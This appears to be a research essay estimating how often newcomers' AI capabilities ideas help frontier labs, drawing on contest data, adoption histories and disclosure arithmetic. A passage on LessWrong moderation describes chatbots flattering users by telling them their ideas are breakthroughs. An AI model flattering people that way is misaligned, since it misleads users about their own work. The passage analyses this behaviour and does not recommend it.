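Interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, is another test case. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. A Stanford team led by Daniel Fu and Tri Dao was trying to make the state-space model, a type of network that needs less computation, as good at language as a Transformer. They tested state-space models on small artificial tasks based partly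 on the Anthropic finding. The models failed, so the team designed a new layer that could do the tasks. Dao and Albert Gu used an induction task again in 2023 when they developed Mamba, a better-known state-space model. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* includes a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model that combines Mamba layers with attention.

A finding from safety research therefore helped shape a design that a large company now uses, though how much it helped is less clear. Work on state-space models was well under way before 2022, and tests of whether a network can recall something it saw earlier are older still, so the Stanford team might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper. In the comments on *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a LessWrong post, one side argued that interpretability may improve many researchers' intuitions in ways that are hard to attribute to any paper. A commenter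 who said they couldn't go into much detail doubted this, felt that the most important intuitions came from elsewhere, and asked for an example. The Stanford work is a fair but small example.

Robertson's 2020 post on making GPT-3 work in steps is closer to what a newcomer might worry about. It appeared on a forum for people concerned about alignment, its title included a term from one of Christiano's alignment proposals, and the technique became one of the most important in the field. So "if not zero" is too strong. But nothing suggests that a lab took the idea from that post, and the game's players had also found it.

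The examples also suggest that any risk comes mainly from experienced people. One commenter on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* was quite concerned that the alignment field had done great harm by speeding up capabilities, but thought a person's first pieces of research were very unlikely to make a huge difference. The commenter worried mainly about people who had been in the field for some time and made headway on its central questions.

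### Who had the ideas

| Idea | Who had it | Evidence when it spread | Did a lab get there separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | An experienced researcher, with academics and other contributors | Public speed records, code and runs of up to 1.5 billion parameters | No known case, though earlier papers came close |
| Step-by-step prompting | Anonymous game players | Informal trials on GPT-3 | Probably, at Google |
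| Squeezing positions to extend context | A pseudonymous hobbyist | A working model and informal tests | Yes, at Meta |
| Changing rotation speeds, then YaRN | An experienced programmer, later with collaborators | Measurements and code | Unclear |

Few of these people were newcomers. Some of the game's players probably were, and Kaiokendev may have been, though nobody can check the research record of a pseudonym, and he had experience training models by June 2023. These are also the two cases in which a lab appears to have found the idea independently. When large developers demonstrably built on an outsider's work, as with Muon and YaRN, the outsiders had technical experience and published code and measurements.

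None of the four ideas spread as a suggestion alone, and each could be tested with little computing power. A run in the speed contest took less than an hour on eight chips, a change to how LLaMA encodes positions could be tested on a home computer, and a prompt could be tested in seconds. These tests gave other people a reason to continue, though they did not show that the ideas would work at the scale of a frontier model, and Muon needed fixes before it did. An outsider whose idea can be tested only by training a very large model has no comparable way to get it adopted, and these cases don't show how often such ideas are good.

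The list also doesn't give a success rate, because it contains only successes. Four adopted ideas would be 4 percent of 100 proposals but 0.004 percent of 100,000, and nobody has counted the proposals. Only optimizers have even a rough count. By 2021 the literature contained hundreds of them, according to a benchmark study by Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig. Only a handful have been widely used in large language models, a rate of perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Michael Crawshaw, a mathematician quoted by the Simons Foundation, called the rest a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". Nearly all of the hundreds came from trained researchers who had run experiments.

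Outsiders can identify few ideas that frontier labs have adopted even from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes many later improvements that nobody had published outside the contest's repository. Some may work only in very small models, and labs may be using others without having said so.

Most of the documented adoptions come from companies that publish their methods, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta. OpenAI's use of YaRN is public only because the company released the models that contain it. Labs keep other adoptions secret, so the true number must be higher than the known number, perhaps several times higher. But unreported failures almost certainly far outnumber unreported successes.

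## What do open contests and unsolicited claims say about the rate?

Organisers of an open contest can count failed entries as well as successful ones. In spring 2026 OpenAI ran a contest that drew more than 2,000 attempts to improve a very small language model. About 3 percent reached the verified leaderboard, and OpenAI chose under half a percent as highlights of the main competition. The share of newcomers' ideas that would help a frontier lab is probably far lower than either figure, because entrants had to supply working code and the contest did not involve large models.

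Unsolicited claims to have made a breakthrough are also common. They are much weaker evidence about the rate, because hardly anyone tests them.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest ran from 18 March to 30 April. Entrants trained a language model to predict web text from a fixed dataset. The model and its training code together had to fit into 16 MB, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The contest rewarded a low loss within these limits, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun, which produced Muon, rewarded reaching a set loss quickly.

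OpenAI scored each model in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Encoding a token takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and three bits if the model gave it one eighth, so better predictions produce lower scores. OpenAI supplied a simple starting model that scored 1.2244.

According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people took part in the Parameter Golf contest, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents. The cloud company Runpod sponsored $1 million of computing power, and its *OpenAI Parameter Golf* describes the contest as valuing creativity over credentials. However, OpenAI did not say how many entrants were newcomers.

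In its contest terms, OpenAI (2026) asked for the trained model, the code, a training log and a short description of the approach, so nobody could enter with a suggestion alone. To set a record, an entry also had to beat the previous one by a fixed margin, with enough repeated runs to make a lucky result unlikely, according to *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, a copy of the contest's FAQ.

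Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) give the fullest count of the results in *Parameter Golf*. They collected 2,037 submissions from the contest's public repository and had 1,810 after removing duplicates. They found no score for 332 of these and set aside another 48 whose scores were suspiciously good.

| Outcome | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a plausible score | 1,430 of 1,810 | 79% |
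| Reached the verified leaderboard | 61 of 1,810 | 3.4% |
| Highlighted by OpenAI from the record track | 9 of more than 2,000 | under 0.5% |
| Highlighted by OpenAI from either track | 24 of more than 2,000 | about 1% |

The highlights are a poor measure of success. OpenAI chose the nine from the record track to represent the range of results it had hoped for, so it may have left out others that were just as good. The other 15 came from a separate track for experimental approaches, where OpenAI cared more about whether an idea was interesting than about its score. The leaderboard share is more informative, but it also leaves out some good ideas, because an entry that would have set a record could miss the leaderboard if someone else posted a better one a day earlier.

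OpenAI also reports that half of the entries on the experimental leaderboard beat the starting model, but that model was deliberately naive and therefore easy to beat. Its evaluation code cut the test text into separate blocks, so the model had to predict the first words of each block with almost no context. Entrants overlapped the blocks and improved the score by 0.032 without changing the model. A frontier lab would gain nothing from that correction. The best experimental entry scored 1.12, a level the main competition had reached after five days.

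Those first five days produced nearly two-thirds of the contest's total improvement. The best verified score fell from about 1.12 to 1.064 over the next 30 days, and only to 1.058 in the last eight. When hundreds of people search the same small area, they find the easy gains quickly. Frontier labs have searched their own models for years, so a newcomer's idea is more like an entry from the contest's last week than from its first.

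### How many of the contest's ideas were new, and how many worked?

According to OpenAI, many submissions were small changes to an entry already near the top. This helped good ideas spread and improve, but the 2,000 submissions therefore contained far fewer than 2,000 ideas. Paudel and Sheshappanavar sorted them into 84 techniques.

Even the highlighted entries drew heavily on earlier work. One combined improvements from previous entries and got them to work in a deeper model. Two applied versions of GPTQ, a published method for compressing a trained model. OpenAI credited only one of the nine with adding new mechanisms from scratch. That entrant, who went by aquariouseworkman, introduced two ways of giving the model more information about neighbouring words, and each later appeared in more than 500 submissions. Outsiders can clearly have ideas that other people want to use, though here those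 people were competing on the same task, with the same code, and could try the idea in ten minutes.

Wide use wasn't proof that a technique helped. Paudel and Sheshappanavar first compared the average score of the entries that used each technique with the average of those that did not:

**Apparent gain = average score without the technique − average score with it**

On this measure GPTQ had a gain of 0.155, one of the largest in the contest. But nearly all the strong entries in the later weeks used GPTQ, along with everything else entrants had learned by then, while the entries without it were mostly weak early ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar therefore repeated the comparison among only the 429 entries that scored below 1.10. GPTQ's advantage disappeared and turned slightly negative, and almost every other technique lost its advantage too. Of the 70 techniques common enough to test, they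 name five that kept a clear advantage. At least four of those came from earlier publications, two of them from the 1980s.

The largest of the five advantages is doubtful. It belonged to n-gram backoff, an old method that predicts the next piece of text by looking up what usually followed the last few pieces. Competitive entries that used it averaged 0.080 lower (lower is better) than the others. Every entry in that comparison scored below 1.10, so those with n-gram backoff must have averaged below 1.02. The best score OpenAI had verified was 1.058, so the apparent advantage depends on unverified scores.

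Five techniques out of 70 is 7 percent, near the bottom of the range from re-tests of published Transformer changes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Paudel and Sheshappanavar ran no experiments of their own. Entrants usually changed several things at once, so a technique could look good or bad because of the others used with it.

The entries with the best scores were the least reliable. The 48 entries that Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside all reported scores below 0.9, and the researchers suspected that the test text had leaked into those models. A few other entries reported scores between 0.9 and 1.0, but none were verified. OpenAI noticed that when an entry got an unusually strong score by breaking the rules, other people's coding agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. A newcomer whose first experiment beats the standard method by a wide margin has more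 reason to suspect a mistake than a discovery, particularly if an agent wrote the code.

### From contest entries to frontier models

The entrants chose to compete, so they were probably more skilled and confident than the average person with an idea. They also had a fixed target, a working baseline and a score within minutes. Someone who thinks of an idea while reading about alignment usually has none of these. The contest's success rate should therefore be higher than the rate for newcomers' untested ideas.

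The models were also tiny, so the results are a poor guide to which ideas would help a frontier model. At six bits per parameter, a common choice in the contest, 16 MB holds about 21 million parameters before any further compression. The model in Tencent's re-tests was more than 50 times that size, and DeepSeek's largest is about 75,000 times. Much of the contestants' effort went into fitting a model under the size limit, which is a much milder problem for frontier labs.

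OpenAI does not report using any entrant's method in its own models, but labs seldom disclose such details, so it may have used some. It was free to use them, since it required entrants to release their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. OpenAI also warned entrants in its terms that other people's ideas might be similar or identical to theirs. Companies include such clauses to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning is very weak evidence that OpenAI already had the entrants' ideas.

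OpenAI listed finding talent among its goals for the contest and said it had worked well for that purpose.

The contest also showed how hard it is for a lab to evaluate outsiders' ideas, even when it asks for them. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, more than its staff could read, so it built an AI system to sort them and flag some for human review. An unsolicited idea, with no code in a standard format, would be harder to process.

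*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes another 2026 contest with a similar rate of outright failure. The organisers invited people to build AI systems that solve linguistics olympiad problems with limited computing power. In a month, 46 teams made 731 submissions, of which 19 percent did not run successfully. The best entry scored more than twice as high as the organisers' strongest baseline using the same model, largely by improving how the system generated and handled its answers. Outsiders can evidently make big gains where nobody has yet tried hard, although the leading teams mostly arrived at the same method.

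### Claims of AI-assisted breakthroughs

People can claim a breakthrough on a forum without having a working test. LessWrong's moderators see many such posts because they review every new user's first submission. They also publish the posts they reject, as *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, so outsiders can read them.

In July 2025, Raemon, a moderator, described in *Raemon's Shortform* a surge of new users who believed they had discovered some emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. Raemon first estimated 10 to 20 a day, but a colleague's count suggested about 8, up from less than one. Moderators were processing about 30 new users each morning, and Raemon thought they probably rejected more than three-quarters of them for posting low-quality AI-written text.

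These figures don't show how common such claims are elsewhere, since chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. Another member spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of material, and they all suggested the site. Also, many of the posts were about an AI that had supposedly become aware, not about a method for making AI more capable.

Raemon reported that by early 2026 there were fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more about machine learning experiments that the user and a chatbot had worked on for months. The users often admitted to having no expertise but had made what seemed a good-faith effort to check the work. Their posts sounded plausible at first glance but usually did not explain why the experiment should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. These users are much closer to the newcomers who worry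 about capabilities ideas, but Raemon did not count them separately.

LessWrong can reject a post without judging its idea. Under a policy it announced in March 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, software automatically rejects a post if it scores above a certain threshold for AI-written text. This check would reject a sound idea written in a chatbot's prose, and passing it doesn't show that an idea has any value.

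Chatbots can make people much too confident in their ideas. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Justis Mills, 2025) gives a plausible explanation. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it very good at inferring things about the writer. Developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. The resulting chatbot can infer what a particular user hopes to hear and lean towards saying it. Someone who writes like a serious researcher on the verge of a discovery gets the replies that a great researcher's assistant would give in a film.

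In Mills's experience, a chatbot will call almost any reasonably coherent idea good. Asking it to be brutally honest doesn't help much, because it then criticises everything. If a chatbot praised 95 percent of the ideas that would work and 90 percent of those that wouldn't, its praise would raise the estimated chance that an idea works from 1 percent to less than 1.1 percent, though it might raise the user's confidence much more. Mills was writing in mid-2025 from experience and individual cases, and newer models may flatter people less. Still, the experiment in which expert reviewers overrated an AI system's research proposals suggests that even specialists can mistake fluent writing for a good idea.

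*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* suggests a quick check in which the person decides beforehand how much weight to give a leading model's answer, then opens a new chat with memory of earlier conversations turned off and asks for a critical analysis without revealing whose work it is. If the idea survives, the next step is an experiment that could prove it wrong. A commenter objected that scientists often work in other ways, and proposed asking whether the person really knows the state of the art in the field. Most newcomers would find that test harder to pass.

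The post also warns against dismissing an idea because a chatbot was involved, since an idea's validity depends on its content, not its source.

### Claims to hold the secret of AGI

Some people claim to know something that would lead to AGI but refuse to describe it because they consider it too dangerous. In an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's strategy, one participant argued that a few people should have funding to work on ideas they can't safely share. Another replied that many people in AI say they have such secrets, and that several of them have fairly impressive achievements, but nothing close to what would make the claim believable. This participant thought that, without other evidence, outsiders should assume there is about zero chance that any given researcher's secrets could produce AGI.

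The reasoning is sound, although nobody has counted the claims. If 200 researchers say they hold such a secret and one of them does, each has a 0.5 percent chance of being that one, given nothing else to distinguish them. If none of them does, the number of claims is the same but the chance is zero.

The participant who doubted these claims also suggested that someone making one could gain credibility without revealing the secret by demonstrating what the idea makes possible, letting a trusted third party evaluate it, or publishing other similarly impressive work. A newcomer with an untested idea can rarely do any of these.

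By the same argument, a newcomer's private conviction is little evidence that an idea is dangerous, because many people feel sure they have found something important and nearly all of them are wrong. This applies most strongly to someone who thinks they have found a route to AGI, like the LessWrong member with an architecture that might take 3 to 5 years. A claim to have cut training costs by 1 percent is much less extraordinary, and ordinary test results could support it.

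### What can a run of failures rule out?

Experts who reassure newcomers often rely on never having seen such an idea succeed. The rule of three, a shortcut from statistics, shows how much a record like that can prove. If a share *p* of ideas work, the chance that *n* independent ideas all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures is the one at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

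**(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

With no successes in *n* cases, the success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is an upper limit rather than a best guess, since the true rate could be zero.

At eight posts a day, LessWrong's queue would receive 2,920 a year. If somebody had properly tested a capabilities idea from each post and none had worked, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 ÷ 2,920, or about 0.1 percent. If the test recognised only 80 percent of the ideas that work, the limit would rise to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 2,920), or about 0.13 percent.

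The moderators rejected these posts without testing them, and many contained no capabilities idea. None counts towards *n*, so a year of rejections sets no limit on the rate.

Copies don't count separately either, and the Parameter Golf entries borrowed heavily from one another. If no frontier lab had ever used anything from the contest, the upper limit on the share of outsiders' ideas that are useful to labs would be about 3.6 percent (3 divided by 84 techniques), not 0.15 percent (3 divided by 2,000 entries).

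Personal experience sets an even looser limit. A researcher who has seen 30 newcomers' ideas all fail can rule out a success rate above about 10 percent. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the researcher would have to see about 3,000 independent ideas properly tested with no successes.

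## How much difference could one rare insight make?

A low success rate is reassuring only if the rare success is not very large. Suppose that a lab could use one newcomer's idea in 100,000. If that idea cuts the cost of training by 2 percent, hardly anyone needs to worry about it, but if it makes training 100 times as efficient, it could change the course of the field. The rule of three gives the same result in both cases because it only puts an upper limit on the estimated success rate and doesn't account for how much a success is worth.

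Most improvements to language models have been small, but a very few have been large enough to account for much of the total gain. The effect of a typical idea is therefore a poor guide to how much the rarest one could matter. However, even a major idea makes a large difference to a lab only if the lab would otherwise have gone without it for some time.

### How concentrated have the gains been?

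In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which changes produced that gain.

Researchers began with a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements multiplied the computation needed by less than 1.5, and a few roughly doubled it. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten at this small scale.

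They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that the Transformer replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
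|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Because efficiency gains multiply, the shares come from logarithms:

**Share = log(gain from one change) ÷ log(total gain)**

For the Transformer, log(352) ÷ log(3,360) is 0.72. DeepMind researchers published the better balance between model size and data in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla. Their finding corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. That rule had led developers to train models that were too large on too little data.

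Developers with small budgets gained far less from the same ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about a millionth of the 2023 budget, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold in total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, and adds that a leap in algorithm quality would bring limited benefits until developers had enough computing power to exploit it. Some ideas might even harm small models while improving large ones.

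Researchers at Google and DeepMind produced the two largest gains. Outsiders contributed to the Transformer by introducing the attention mechanism in 2014, but they were expert academics in Montreal who published experiments.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because the study extends trends by about five orders of magnitude, as Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. An earlier version of the study, which extended the trends to a somewhat larger scale, gave a total gain of over 20,000 instead of 3,360. The ranking of the changes is more robust than the totals. When the researchers made the difference between the two designs' scaling trends 25 percent larger or smaller, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain.

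Ho also thinks better training data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. Millidge had argued this in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. They found that newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that many new recipes mainly helped by keeping large training runs from breaking down, which a small test doesn't measure.

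This result doesn't contradict the finding about the Transformer, because all the recipes in the comparison were for Transformers. It suggests that the years between major design changes are mostly spent on steady data work. A newcomer might suggest a better way to filter web pages, but much of the gain comes from building and testing the filter.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, comes to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to its training rule, better learning algorithms probably made training less than ten times as efficient between 2018 and early 2026. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small public model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. It costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. Byrnes suggests that the saving could break down like this:

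**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600**

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has far more experience and gives larger figures. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. One tenfold improvement has the same effect as nearly 13 improvements of 1.2 multiplied together, so if labs find one for every dozen small ones, the large ones contribute about as much as the small ones. Byrnes suspects Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when a company buys more chips, runs them less efficiently at first, and then recovers the loss through clever engineering.

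Progress in other kinds of software has been smoother. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace studied several decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving, and found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve, although the estimates required a lot of judgement. Progress in machine learning could also look smoother over a longer period, since Gundlach and colleagues' result depends heavily on a single change of design.

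### Why the average misleads

Suppose that of 1,000 ideas, 990 are worthless, nine are worth 1 point each, and one is worth 300 points. The average value is 309 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.31 points.

A random sample of 50 of these ideas cannot give an estimate close to the true average. The sample has a 95 percent chance of missing the idea worth 300 points, and the estimate will then usually be between 0 and 0.02 points, which is far too low. If the sample includes that idea, the estimate will be at least 6 points, about 20 times too high.

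If an expert has heard 50 newcomers' ideas and found them all useless or minor, that is very little evidence about the average value of newcomers' ideas, because most of the value could come from a rare idea the expert hasn't heard. The expert may still be right about those 50 ideas, and about the next one.

How serious this problem is depends on how quickly large successes become rare. A common way to describe this is a power law, in which the chance that an idea is worth more than some large amount *x* is proportional to:

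***x*<sup>−α</sup>**

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 4, ideas ten times as valuable are 10,000 times as rare, so they add almost nothing to the total value. If α is 1.5, they are only about 32 times as rare, so they make up a substantial part of it.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out what this means for a company choosing which ideas to test. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed product to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. If the tail is thin, the company should run a few large tests, because small tests are too noisy to measure a typical idea's effect well. If the tail is heavy enough, it should test many ideas on fewer users each, because the largest successes stand out even in a noisy test and account for most of the value. Under the researchers' main assumptions, the tail counts as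 thin if the distribution has a finite third moment (roughly, a finite average of the cubed values), which for a power law means an α above 3.

In an earlier version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (2018), the same group analysed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and estimated α at between 1 and 2, which is a very heavy tail. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a post in a marketing newsletter, quotes their finding that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of the gains. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), by four of the same researchers, also reports heavy tails at Facebook and eBay.

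These ideas came from professional engineers, and Bing screened them before testing, so the figures don't measure how often newcomers succeed. They do show that a few ideas can produce most of the gains, even in a product that skilled people have been improving for years. Skilled people have also spent years improving frontier labs' training processes, but that alone doesn't rule out a large improvement.

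However, the advice to run many small tests may not carry over to AI training. A test on fewer Bing users is noisier but still right on average, whereas a test on a smaller language model can be wrong in a consistent direction. Small tests would have understated the Transformer's advantage, for example, because it was much smaller at small scale. A lab could therefore miss some of the most valuable ideas no matter how many small tests it ran.

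Some kinds of ideas also have a maximum value. Byrnes notes that a company can't use more than 100 percent of its chips' capacity. If a training run already uses 40 percent, keeping the chips busier can improve it by at most a factor of 2.5. A new way for models to learn has no obvious limit of this kind. To judge whether an idea could be one of the very large ones, a newcomer can first estimate the gain if it worked perfectly.

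### Do single discoveries matter?

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Millidge objected to widespread secrecy partly because he thought it rested on the mistaken idea that a lone genius will solve a field's central problem while everyone else's work matters little. He accepted that a few people have vastly more impact than the median researcher, but said that almost every field still depends on many contributors. He argued that if only the machine learning experts of 2012 had known about later advances, nearly everyone who has contributed since could not have entered the field.

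Millidge does not rule out a very valuable idea. He says anyone who really has found a completely new technique that speeds up training 100-fold should generally not share it.

A LessWrong member shared the essay in December 2023, and the discussion, *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, turned to whether the essay was right about science. One critic argued that the question is about ideas rather than people, because a field with thousands of contributors can still owe most of its progress to a few "compact generators", such as quantum mechanics or the idea of training very deep neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting them repeatedly in small steps). In the critic's view, most of the later work applies these ideas, which takes skill, but people can divide up the work once they know the main idea.

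The member who had shared the essay replied that putting a theory into practice is arguably more important than the theory itself, citing steelmaking, where practice was far ahead of theory. The critic answered that nobody can apply a theory before someone has thought of it. Both points can be true. The Transformer was a compact idea that led to much later progress, but its 352-fold gain appeared only because companies spent years learning to train much larger models.

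For someone deciding whether to share an idea, a more useful question is how long everyone else would have taken to find it. The participants compared two inventions from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T.

Bell Labs invented the transistor, the small electronic switch that replaced the vacuum tube, while other groups, including one at Purdue University, were working on the same problem. The inventors worried that somebody would patent a similar device first. If they had failed, someone else would probably have invented the transistor soon afterwards.

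Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, looks different because it seems to have been years ahead of other work. Engineers had assumed that telegraph messages, speech and other signals each needed their own kind of equipment. Shannon showed that any channel has a capacity and any source of messages has an information content, both measurable in bits. As long as the content is below the capacity, the messages can be sent with almost no errors. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a LessWrong discussion about discoveries that nobody else was close to making, puts the nearest earlier work about 20 years before Shannon's and describes it as lacking the core ideas.

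One participant in the infohazards discussion disputed the Shannon example, arguing that somebody else would soon have found the same solution. The participant thought Shannon, who had worked on encryption during the war, was among the first hundred or so people to meet the practical problem of errors in messages. A reader can usually correct a garbled letter in an ordinary telegram from context, but a single error can ruin an encrypted one. The participant asked for a practical task that would have taken at least five years longer without Shannon.

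Shannon's defender gave efficient error-correcting codes as an example. These add a few extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, invented the first one within a few years of Shannon's theory, and nobody had come close in the previous century. Another participant replied that digital computers had only just made such codes practical, and that any of thousands of engineers could have worked one out by hand.

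Such arguments are hard to settle because once a discovery is famous, other people can no longer make it independently. One commenter in the discussion of counterfactual discoveries noted that historians can be fairly sure a discovery was ahead of its time only if people ignored it for years, as they did Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, so Mendel's earlier discovery may have made little difference.

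The two sides found a plausible reason for the contrast between the inventions. Several groups looked for a better electronic switch because everyone could see that it would be useful, whereas before Shannon it wasn't clear that there was a problem to solve.

Most capabilities ideas that worry newcomers are more like the transistor than Shannon's work, because they serve obvious goals such as cheaper training. A newcomer who saw a problem that nobody else had noticed could be in Shannon's position, but Shannon was a trained mathematician at one of the world's best laboratories, and he published proofs. An equally deep but untested suggestion would be much harder to recognise.

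### Could a test miss part of a future approach?

Millidge wanted people to call an idea dangerous only if they had strong evidence that, among other things, it worked at scale on real machine learning systems. Byrnes objected that this condition would exclude ideas for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

Byrnes compared today's systems to airplanes, and future AI to a rocket in a world that has never seen one. Rocket fuel would not improve an airplane, and early rockets wouldn't fly until inventors had supplied the missing parts, but inventing the fuel would still be progress towards a rocket. Byrnes thinks the most dangerous AI research of this kind is in theoretical neuroscience, where little-known researchers build models of the brain that don't yet do anything impressive. He reasons that a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for very powerful AI, so every piece of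 that understanding is a step towards it.

If he is right, the success rates from re-tests of published ideas don't apply to such pieces, because rocket fuel would fail a re-test. The estimate that 0.1 to 5 percent of newcomers' ideas work covers only ideas that improve current systems.

But a piece that does nothing by itself is also hard for others to use. A lab that read about it would see no gain in its own experiments and have little reason to pursue it. Byrnes accepts much of this. He expects that somebody has already proposed the next approach, and that it hasn't caught on because it looks implausible or doesn't work well yet.

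Disclosing one part of an approach early may not save any time either. Suppose a new approach needs four parts, which different groups would discover in 3, 5, 8 and 10 years. Publishing the 5-year part today saves no time, because the approach still can't be completed until year 10. Publishing the 10-year part today allows it to be completed in year 8, two years sooner. A newcomer can't know which part would be discovered last.

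This example is too reassuring if one part helps people find the others, or if a convincing part persuades more people to look for them. A published idea also stays available, so a lab could pick it up years later when the other parts exist. Byrnes expects the next approach to need very little computing power. If he is right, many more groups could use it once it worked. His argument is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that an idea is harmless. It is weaker evidence that any particular newcomer's untested theory is dangerous, because nearly every theory that doesn't improve current systems could be described as part of a future one.

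### A large idea may be due soon anyway

A rough way to combine an idea's size with the time brought forward is:

**Added progress = log<sub>10</sub>(efficiency gain) × time brought forward**

If a lab would have found a tenfold improvement in three months anyway, disclosing it adds 1 × 3 = 3 units, because the logarithm of 10 is 1. A 1.2-fold improvement has a logarithm of about 0.08. If nobody else would have found it for five years, disclosing it adds 0.08 × 60, or nearly 5 units, so the smaller improvement makes more difference by this measure. The measure leaves out some things that could matter, such as whether a three-month lead lets a lab make further discoveries sooner.

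Ho guesses that better algorithms and data together reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, a 1.2-fold improvement is worth about a month of normal progress, and a tenfold improvement is worth a year. But if Davidad's experience is typical, a top lab would reach the same idea by the next quarter anyway, so hearing it from a newcomer would bring that year of progress forward by only about three months.

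An idea's value is probably related to how soon others would have found it, because ideas whose value is obvious attract the most competitors. One LessWrong commenter described even the Transformer as a small step beyond other designs of its time and quite predictable in advance. If so, the largest gain in the record might have arrived only a little later without the people who introduced it. The most worrying idea would be very valuable and hard to think of, but easy to confirm once explained.

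The correction to OpenAI's 2020 training rule had some of these features. The advice to train a smaller model on more data fits in a sentence. The mistake lasted for two years, and correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. But Byrnes points out that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took a series of very expensive runs. A newcomer who guessed the answer in 2020 could not have afforded to show that it was right.

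## How cautious should a newcomer be by default?

By default, a newcomer can describe an untested capabilities idea in public, because the expected harm is tiny. Even on cautious assumptions, one obscure post would give a frontier lab one working idea about four minutes sooner on average. Adding code and convincing results could make the post's expected effect 250 times as large, so a newcomer has much more reason to be careful once an idea has passed a serious test.

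### A worked example

The numbers below go into the four-part formula for the expected effect of disclosing an idea, and all of them are assumptions. For an obscure post about an untested idea, with 30 days as the time brought forward:

**0.1 (new) × 0.05 (works) × 0.02 (uptake) × 30 days = 0.003 days**

The first number assumes the lab already has nine out of ten such ideas. The second is the top of the estimated range for newcomers' ideas, and the third is 20 times the earlier guess for a post without results. The 30 days allow for a lab that would have reached the idea on its own within a quarter, as in Davidad's experience, but needs a few weeks to notice the post and test the idea. With less cautious values of 1 percent for the chance that the idea works and 0.1 percent for uptake, the effect drops to under three seconds.

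Now suppose the newcomer publishes the same idea with working code and a convincing small-scale result:

**0.1 (new) × 0.5 (works) × 0.5 (uptake) × 30 days = 0.75 days**

That is 18 hours. With the result, the idea is ten times as likely to work, and with both the result and the code, a lab is 25 times as likely to use an idea that works.

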